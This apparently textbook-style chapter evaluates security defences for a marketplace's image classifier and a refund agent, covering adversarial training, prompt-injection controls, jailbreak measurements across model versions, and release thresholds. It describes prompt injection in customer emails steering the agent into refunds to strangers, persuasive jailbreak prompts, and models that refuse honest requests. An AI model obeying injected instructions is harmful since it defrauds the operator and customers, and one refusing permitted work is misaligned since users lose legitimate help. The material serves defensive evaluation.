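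Developers can still make the boundary stronger. The simplest way is to mark emails and web pages as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in them, but the model still reads the marked text in the same stream as its instructions. A stricter method called CaMeL turns the user's request into program steps and labels the data they handle. Rules then limit where each piece of data may go. If the marketplace's agent reads an account number in a customer's email, a rule can prevent it from sending money to that account, even if the email's instructions lead the model to try. However, someone has to write the rules, and tasks with unpredictable steps are hard to fit into them.

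OWASP also describes a "Rule of Two" for agents. Without human supervision, an agent should do at most two of these in one session:

- read untrusted content
- use private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate with the outside world

The marketplace's refund agent does all three, since it reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The marketplace could require an employee to approve refunds, or it could divide the work between the agent and an ordinary program. The agent might fill in a form with only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and the program could then check the order and pay the refund.

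The test results show which permissions to narrow first. Attacks on this agent reached 12 of 100 goals. Suppose nine of these were refunds to a stranger's account, and the other three were emails that sent a customer's order details to someone else. If the payment system allows refunds only to the original payment card, it blocks all nine, whatever the model writes. A similar rule for outgoing emails blocks the other three. These rules have to be enforced outside the model. Checking the agent's identity doesn't replace them, because an agent that has followed hidden instructions still logs in with its own valid credentials.

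Human approval is useful for actions that a fixed rule can't judge. If the agent handles 400 refunds a day and an employee spends two minutes on each of the largest 10%, the reviews take 80 minutes a day. The employee should see the order and payment details from the company's own records, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's summary.

Coker reports that OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third place in the same list. OWASP uses the term for giving a model too many tools or permissions, or too much autonomy. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* adds that developers should assume users can discover the model's hidden instructions, and should keep passwords and access tokens out of them.

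### Automated advice

A fixed rule table, like the one at the start of this section, always gives the same advice for the same results, and anyone can check why, but it keeps giving old advice until someone updates it. OWASP's guide, for example, lists defensive distillation as an option against adversarial images, with a warning about its effectiveness. A program that copied the list without the warning could recommend a defence that Carlini and Wagner's attacks beat every time. OWASP does adapt its advice to the attacker. For attacks built on a substitute model, it leaves out rate limits and hidden confidence scores because they don't interfere with the attacker's search.

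Evaluators can also look up the attack in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that also lists mitigations, such as making the model more robust or limiting the number of queries. It gives security teams common names for attacks and defences, and a starting list of options. But the entry for an attack is the same whether it succeeds on 2% or 90% of inputs, so the catalogue isn't enough to determine which mitigation is worthwhile for a particular operator.

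A language model can use the whole report, including the operator's costs and budget, and explain its advice in plain words. But it can also recommend a defence that doesn't fit the threat model, invent evidence or give different advice when asked again. Reports on prompt injection also contain the text of successful attacks, which might influence the model that writes the advice. It is safer if the rule table chooses the candidate defences and the language model only explains them, with the measured counts beside each one for a person to check.

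Auto-ART, the testing tool that Talluri presents, links attacks to ATLAS entries and recommends ways to fix weaknesses. Talluri tests how well the tool screens and ranks models, how quickly it runs and whether its software works, but these experiments don't establish whether following the recommendations would lower the attack success rate.

The screening could lead to wrong advice because it can miss masked gradients. Auto-ART calculates the average size of the loss gradient and treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking. Defensive distillation can make the gradient zero, which this check would not catch. The tool would then flag the model only if both of its other signals indicated masking. If it missed the problem, attacks might fail because of the masking rather than because the model is robust, and a rule table would have no basis for recommending a defence.

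Two of the ten models in Talluri's test exceeded the limit. RobustBench lists no stronger attack that lowered the robust accuracy of either one, so both may be false alarms. Talluri chose the limit to detect at least 92% of 12 known cases of masking, so the reported detection rate of 92% partly reflects that choice.

### One recommendation for the marketplace

The classifier's 70.0% attack success rate is for attackers who know its weights, which sellers don't. If 1% of 10,000 uploads are attacks, even a perfect defence would prevent only about 63 of the mistakes they cause. Adversarial training would add about 750 mistakes on honest uploads if it lowered clean accuracy by 7.6 points, the CIFAR-10 average. That average is only a rough guide for the marketplace, and the result could change because mislabelling medicines does more harm, but there is a defence with fewer drawbacks to try first.

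The tester recommends that employees review a product once its seller has uploaded 20 almost identical photographs of it. The evidence comes from the earlier black-box test, in which the tester recorded the number of queries before each success:

| Uploads allowed per photograph | Photographs fooled, of 1,000 | Photographs tried per success | Uploads per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 3,240 |
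| 300 | 200 | 5 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 12 | 83 | 1,657 |

The limit cuts the success rate from 25% to 1.2%, with an uncertainty interval of 0.7% to 2.1%. It hardly changes the total number of uploads per success, because a seller can give up early and try another photograph. The limit mainly benefits products where the seller needs a particular item in the wrong category and has only a few photographs of it. It would do much less to stop a seller who doesn't care which item gets through or who keeps taking new photographs.

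The evidence is strong for the attack in the test and weak for attackers who adapt. The tester hasn't tried attacks built on a substitute model, or altered photographs that avoid looking alike to the monitoring software. The recommendation should therefore state in advance which results would withdraw it:

- Attacks built on a substitute model fool more than 5% of photographs within 20 uploads. The limit would then leave too many attacks untouched, and the tester should consider adversarial training after all.
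- Attackers who crop the photographs or use several accounts avoid the review often enough to fool more than 5%.
- The rule sends more than 1 in 100 honest products to employees in a trial on last month's uploads.

The marketplace has to set these thresholds based on its own costs. If mislabelling a single medicine would cost it enough, it may want to review every medicine seller's products from the first upload, whatever the tests show.

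## Retesting after a defence is added

Suppose the tester tries attacks built on a substitute model, and they fool the classifier on 80 of 1,000 photographs within 20 uploads. That 8% success rate is above the tester's 5% limit for relying on the upload review, so the marketplace tries a new version of the classifier. This version was trained on attacked photographs and compresses every upload before classifying it. The tester has to measure how much better it withstands attacks and how accurately it classifies honest sellers' photographs.

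### The cost on ordinary inputs

DEEPSEC, the testing platform from Ling and colleagues, has five measures of how a defence affects a system's handling of unaltered inputs. Three of them need only the labels from before and after the defence is added. The marketplace's new version labels 860 of the same 1,000 photographs correctly, compared with 900 for the old one.

| Measure | Formula | Marketplace |
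|---|---|---|
| Change in clean accuracy | accuracy after − accuracy before | 86.0% − 90.0% = −4.0 points |
| Answers rectified | inputs wrong before and right after / all inputs | 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% |
| Answers sacrificed | inputs right before and wrong after / all inputs | 60 / 1,000 = 6.0% |

The change in accuracy equals the rectified share minus the sacrificed share. An operator needs all three numbers, because a defence that rectified 80 answers and sacrificed 120 would also lower accuracy by 4.0 points but would upset twice as many sellers whose photographs used to work. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) calls sacrificed answers "negative flips" and points out that users notice them even when average accuracy has gone up.

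The other two measures use the scores of the inputs that both versions label correctly, here 840 photographs. If p(y) is the score of the correct label and n is the number of these inputs:

change in confidence = sum over these inputs of |p_after(y) − p_before(y)| / n

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the result doesn't show whether the new version is more or less confident. The tester should also report the signed average. If the marketplace still refuses answers below 0.90, the number of correct answers below this threshold matters more. The old version had 45 among 900 correct answers (5.0%). If the new one has 129 among 860 (15.0%), employees have about three times as many correct answers to check.

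Output stability compares all the scores, not just the correct label's. DEEPSEC uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of scores, P and Q, are from their average, M:

divergence = ½ × sum of Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ × sum of Qᵢ × ln(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

It is 0 if the scores are identical and 0.693 if they have nothing in common, so a lower value means a more stable output, despite its name. Suppose a photograph's scores change from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The confidence in the correct label hasn't changed, but the divergence is 0.277. This change would matter to the marketplace if its employees see the two best guesses.

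### The old attacks and the adaptive ones

The tester first reruns the old attacks on the new version with the same settings and then tries attacks that allow for the compression.

| | Old version | New version, old attacks | New version, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without an attack | 900 | 860 | 860 |
| Successful attacks | 630 | 344 | 516 |
| Attack success rate | 70.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
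| Still right under attack | 270 | 516 | 344 |

Under the old attacks, the attack success rate appears to fall by 30 points, but the fall is only 10 points when the attacker knows about the defence. A supplier who ran only the old attacks could truthfully report 40.0% and still mislead the marketplace.

Even the fall from 70.0% to 60.0% slightly overstates the defence's benefit. The new version gets fewer photographs right before any attack, so the two rates have different denominators. Correct answers under attack rise from 270 to 344 per 1,000, a gain of 7.4 percentage points rather than 10.

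The gain also hides some losses. Angioni and colleagues define a robustness negative flip as an input on which no attack succeeded before the update but at least one succeeds afterwards:

robustness negative flips = inputs that withstood every attack on the old version but not on the new one / all inputs

The tester has to run new attacks on each version to calculate this. Suppose 40 of the 270 photographs that withstood the old attacks fail on the new version, and 114 others now withstand attack. That gives the total of 344 and a flip rate of 4.0%. If many of the 40 show medicines, the update could make things worse where mistakes do the most harm. Angioni and colleagues found such flips when they replaced image classifiers with others that were more robust on average.

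They also propose a way to train with fewer flips. For each attacked training image, the developer minimises:

γ × ordinary loss + α × distance from the new model + β × distance from the old model

The three weights add up to 1, and each distance is half the squared difference between the logits. The "new model" is a more robust model that the developer already has and wants to adjust. The last term counts only when the old model labels the attacked image correctly, so the training preserves the old model's correct behaviour. In Angioni and colleagues' experiments, this training reduced both kinds of flip and did better than the methods they compared it with.

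An adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the developers of a defence called Sabre claimed that it lowered the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. A bug in their evaluation code was masking the gradients, and correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The developers then added a component that contained another bug, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below the level without the defence.

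### DEEPSEC's 13 defences and the objection to them

DEEPSEC's test of 13 defences shows how badly an evaluation can go wrong when its attacks don't take the defence into account. Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were "more or less effective", and that most of those designed to label inputs correctly under attack could withstand some attacks. The methods that only detect attacks did about equally well. On CIFAR-10, a simple form of adversarial training called NAT had the highest average score.

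Ling and colleagues created the altered images using an undefended model and then tested each defended model on those same images. Carlini objects that this measures only whether attacks transfer from one model to another, a point he developed in a comment on DEEPSEC's code page, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). If someone built a computer that stored its bytes in an unusual order, existing malware would not work on it, but anyone who rewrote the malware could still exploit the computer's security flaws.

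Several of the attacks were also weaker than they should have been. On handwritten digits, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. For projected gradient descent, DEEPSEC reported 82.4%, compared with 100% in earlier work. It also reported a result that is impossible for a properly working attack, in which success became less likely when the L-infinity budget rose from 0.2 to 0.6, even though a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey.

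Carlini also found mistakes in DEEPSEC's version of adversarial training with projected gradient descent, which used a network that was too small, trained it for 20 epochs instead of 83, and mixed in unaltered images. This may be why NAT scored higher, although stronger attacks had already shown NAT to be less robust. Carlini added that most of the 13 defences offered no robustness against the best attacks known at the time.

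The owner of the code repository replied that the paper says early on that it assumes the attacker knows the model but not the defence. He also argued that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, so nobody can prove that a particular one is the best. Users who wanted to attack a defended model directly could load it into DEEPSEC in place of the undefended one.

Carlini answered that a study limited to transferred attacks should say so in its abstract and wherever it draws general conclusions. A speaker at another conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attackers.

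The reply is right that adaptive attacks depend on skill. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how its authors broke 13 other published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. Even a good adaptive result should therefore be treated as provisional, but that doesn't justify replaying old images. A white-box attacker who had never heard of the defence would still calculate gradients on the defended model, which DEEPSEC's test didn't do.

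The marketplace can still easily check whether known attacks work on the new version by replaying the 630 photographs that fooled the old one. The report should call this a replay and list the result separately from the attack success rate.

### When the defence pays

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, criticise the usual practice of testing as if either all inputs or none were attacks. They combine the two accuracies into a correct classification rate, where ρ is the share of inputs that are attacks:

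correct classification rate = (1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy

Setting this rate equal for the old and new versions gives the break-even formula from the previous section, ρ = 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.074) = 35.1%. If every mistake is equally bad, the defence is worth using only when more than 35.1% of uploads are attacks. The results of the old attacks would have given a break-even point of 14.0%. Samsinger and colleagues found a break-even point of about 17% for a well-known adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, whose clean accuracy was 87.3% instead of 95.2%.

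The marketplace's break-even share of 35.1% is uncertain because it depends on two measured differences. Comparing the versions photograph by photograph gives 95% intervals of 4.0 ± 1.7 points for the loss and 7.4 ± 2.4 points for the gain. Combining the ends of these intervals puts the break-even share between about 19% and 53%. If attacks are rare, their share is below this whole range, so the uncertainty hardly matters.

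Suppose 1% of 10,000 uploads are attacks. The defence prevents 7.4 mistakes on the 100 attacks and adds 396 on the 9,900 ordinary uploads. It would reduce total harm only if a mistake under attack did more than about 54 times as much harm as an ordinary one (396 / 7.4).

The marketplace can check this against its own costs. An average ordinary mistake costs €5.30 and an average mistake under attack costs €5.73, a ratio of about 1.1. Even if every prevented mistake were a medicine passing as something else, at €200 each, the ratio would be only 38. At this level of attacks, the defence would lose money unless the mistakes it adds cost much less than the ordinary ones.

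This calculation assumes that attackers carry on as before. Samsinger and colleagues also consider attackers who stop when attacking no longer pays:

expected gain per attack = success rate × reward − failure rate × penalty − cost of the attempt

The marketplace's attack success rate, counted over all inputs, is 73.0% before the defence and 65.6% after it. Suppose an attempt costs a seller €2, a success brings in €5, and a failure costs another €5 because it can lead to a suspended account. The expected gain per attempt falls from €0.30 to −€0.44, so a seller who knows these figures has no reason to continue. If all attackers gave up and uploaded ordinary photographs instead, the break-even share would fall from 35.1% to 6.3%. That is still well above 1%, and sellers may not know their chances well enough to give up.

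### False refusals, delay and price

A defence for a language model can make it reject honest requests, slow it down and make each reply more expensive. The tester can measure the first of these with a set of harmless requests:

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

Running the same requests before and after adding the defence also shows how many wrong answers the defence corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. The set should include harmless requests that look like attacks, such as an email from a customer whose refund went to a stranger's account.

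A low attack success rate may partly reflect how often a model declines to answer. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models. In one attack, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising and refines them. This attack succeeded on 8.5% of the harmful requests with Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Claude Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the attempts and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. When the models replied, the success rates were almost the same, at 10.1% and 9.7%.

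Not replying to a harmful request counts as a defence, so Fable 5 was safer in this test. But Franco used only harmful requests, so the test does not show whether Fable 5 fails to answer honest ones just as often. An operator comparing the two models also needs their false refusal rates.

The average delay can hide long waits for some users. Suppose a filter adds 0.2 seconds to 95% of emails and sends the other 5% to a slower model, which adds 6 seconds. The average added delay is 0.49 seconds and the median is 0.2, so neither shows the 6-second waits. The tester should report the median with a high percentile, such as the 99th. For an agent, the delay for a whole task is more useful, because a task with 20 filtered steps would take almost 10 seconds longer on average.

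The cost of a defence should include the work that false refusals create. Among 100,000 emails, the filter from the previous section blocks 90 of the 100 attacks, along with 999 honest emails. If 6% of the attacks would have succeeded without the filter, and it blocks these at the same rate as the rest, it prevents 5.4 successes. Running it costs €100, at a tenth of a cent per email. If each blocked honest email takes €2 worth of an employee's time, that adds €1,998. The total is €2,098, or about €390 per prevented success. The filter therefore pays for itself only if a successful attack costs the marketplace more than that on average.

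### A fixed set of attacks and a fresh one

A supplier may change a model every few weeks, and a newer version isn't always safer. Franco also tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. Across the two kinds of attack used on all three models, the success rate was 2.72% against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Most of the increase between the two Fable models came from simple prompts that present the harmful request persuasively, which rose from a 0.42% success rate to 7.63%.

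Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, which weakens this comparison. A model that writes better could make persuasive prompts more effective, so some of the increase may come from the attacker. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 as well would separate its effect from that of the change between Fable versions.

To compare versions, an operator needs to run the same set of attacks on each one. If an attack that used to fail now works, the update has probably broken something. When a system's answers vary between runs, the tester should repeat the attack a few times before drawing that conclusion.

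The fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as models change. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to build varied attacks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. Attacks built for other generations were least successful against Gemma 4, but in all three runs of the search, Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable to attacks built specifically for it. Someone who only replayed attacks found on an older generation would have missed most of Gemma 3's weaknesses.

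A tester therefore also needs a fresh set, built with the same methods and effort against each version. Suppose the supplier updates the marketplace's refund agent and the tester gets these results:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, share of goals reached | 12% | 2% |
| Fresh set, share of goals reached | 18% | 16% |

The agent appears much improved on the fixed set, but hardly any of the improvement carries over to new attacks. The supplier has probably trained the agent on the old attacks or very similar ones. If the tester had run the fresh set only on the new agent, the agent would have appeared to get worse, from 12% to 16%.

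Training on known attacks can also help more generally. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, tested for this kind of overfitting by writing new harmful goals that had little in common with those in HarmBench, a public test set. After further training, the attack success rate on older models fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and by almost as much, 26.1%, on the new goals.

The tester should keep the fresh set away from the supplier until the test is over. Afterwards, the tester can add the attacks that worked to the fixed set, and should build new ones for the next version.

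The judge also has to stay the same. Franco used a panel of five language models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four agreed. Of the 6,840 replies they all assessed, the strictest judge rated 20.0% harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. Switching between those two judges when testing a new version could therefore look like a threefold change in the agent's safety. If a better judge becomes available, the tester can also use it to rescore the saved replies from earlier versions.

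The rule for counting successes matters just as much. The Gemma study found that counting every non-refusal as a success made attacks look 2 to 3 times as successful on the generation they were built for, and 6 to 16 times as successful on other generations. An operator using that rule would get the most misleading results from the fixed set, because its attacks were made for earlier versions.

### Setting the release thresholds first

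Before anyone runs the tests, the operator should decide which results would stop a release. Otherwise people can be tempted to find a reason to dismiss a bad result, especially when the new version is already late.

The break-even calculation can provide one of these thresholds:

largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy = gain in robust accuracy × cost ratio × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The cost ratio is the cost of a mistake under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary one. With attacks at 1% of uploads, a cost ratio of 1.1 and a gain of 7.4 points, the marketplace should accept a loss of less than 0.1 points. Even with a ratio of 38, the limit is 2.8 points. The new version lost 4.0, so the marketplace should keep the old one and look for another defence against attacks built on a substitute model, one that loses fewer points.

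For routine updates, the operator needs a limit on how much worse the system may become under attack. A rule that blocks every measured fall in robust accuracy would stop about half of all harmless updates by chance. A rule that blocks only statistically significant falls would let more harmful updates through when the test is smaller. Suppose a test uses 100 photographs, and the new version does worse on 12 and better on 7. The measured fall is 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 3.5, so the update passes even though it may be seriously harmful.

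A better rule sets a margin and requires the whole interval to stay within it. Suppose the marketplace can tolerate a fall of 3 points, and a test on 1,000 photographs finds that the update does worse on 45 and better on 35. The fall is 1.0 point and the interval extends to 2.8, so the update passes. The test on 100 photographs would be too small to show that the update is safe, so the supplier would have to pay for a larger one.

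Serious failures need a stricter rule than an average. The marketplace could hold back any update that lets a single known attack send money to a stranger's account, however well it does on everything else. For the photograph classifier, where some medicines will always get through, it could set a separate margin using the 200 extra medicines. Cisco's suggested limits for language models could be a starting point for the margins, but the operator has to adjust them to the size of its tests and the consequences of its own mistakes.
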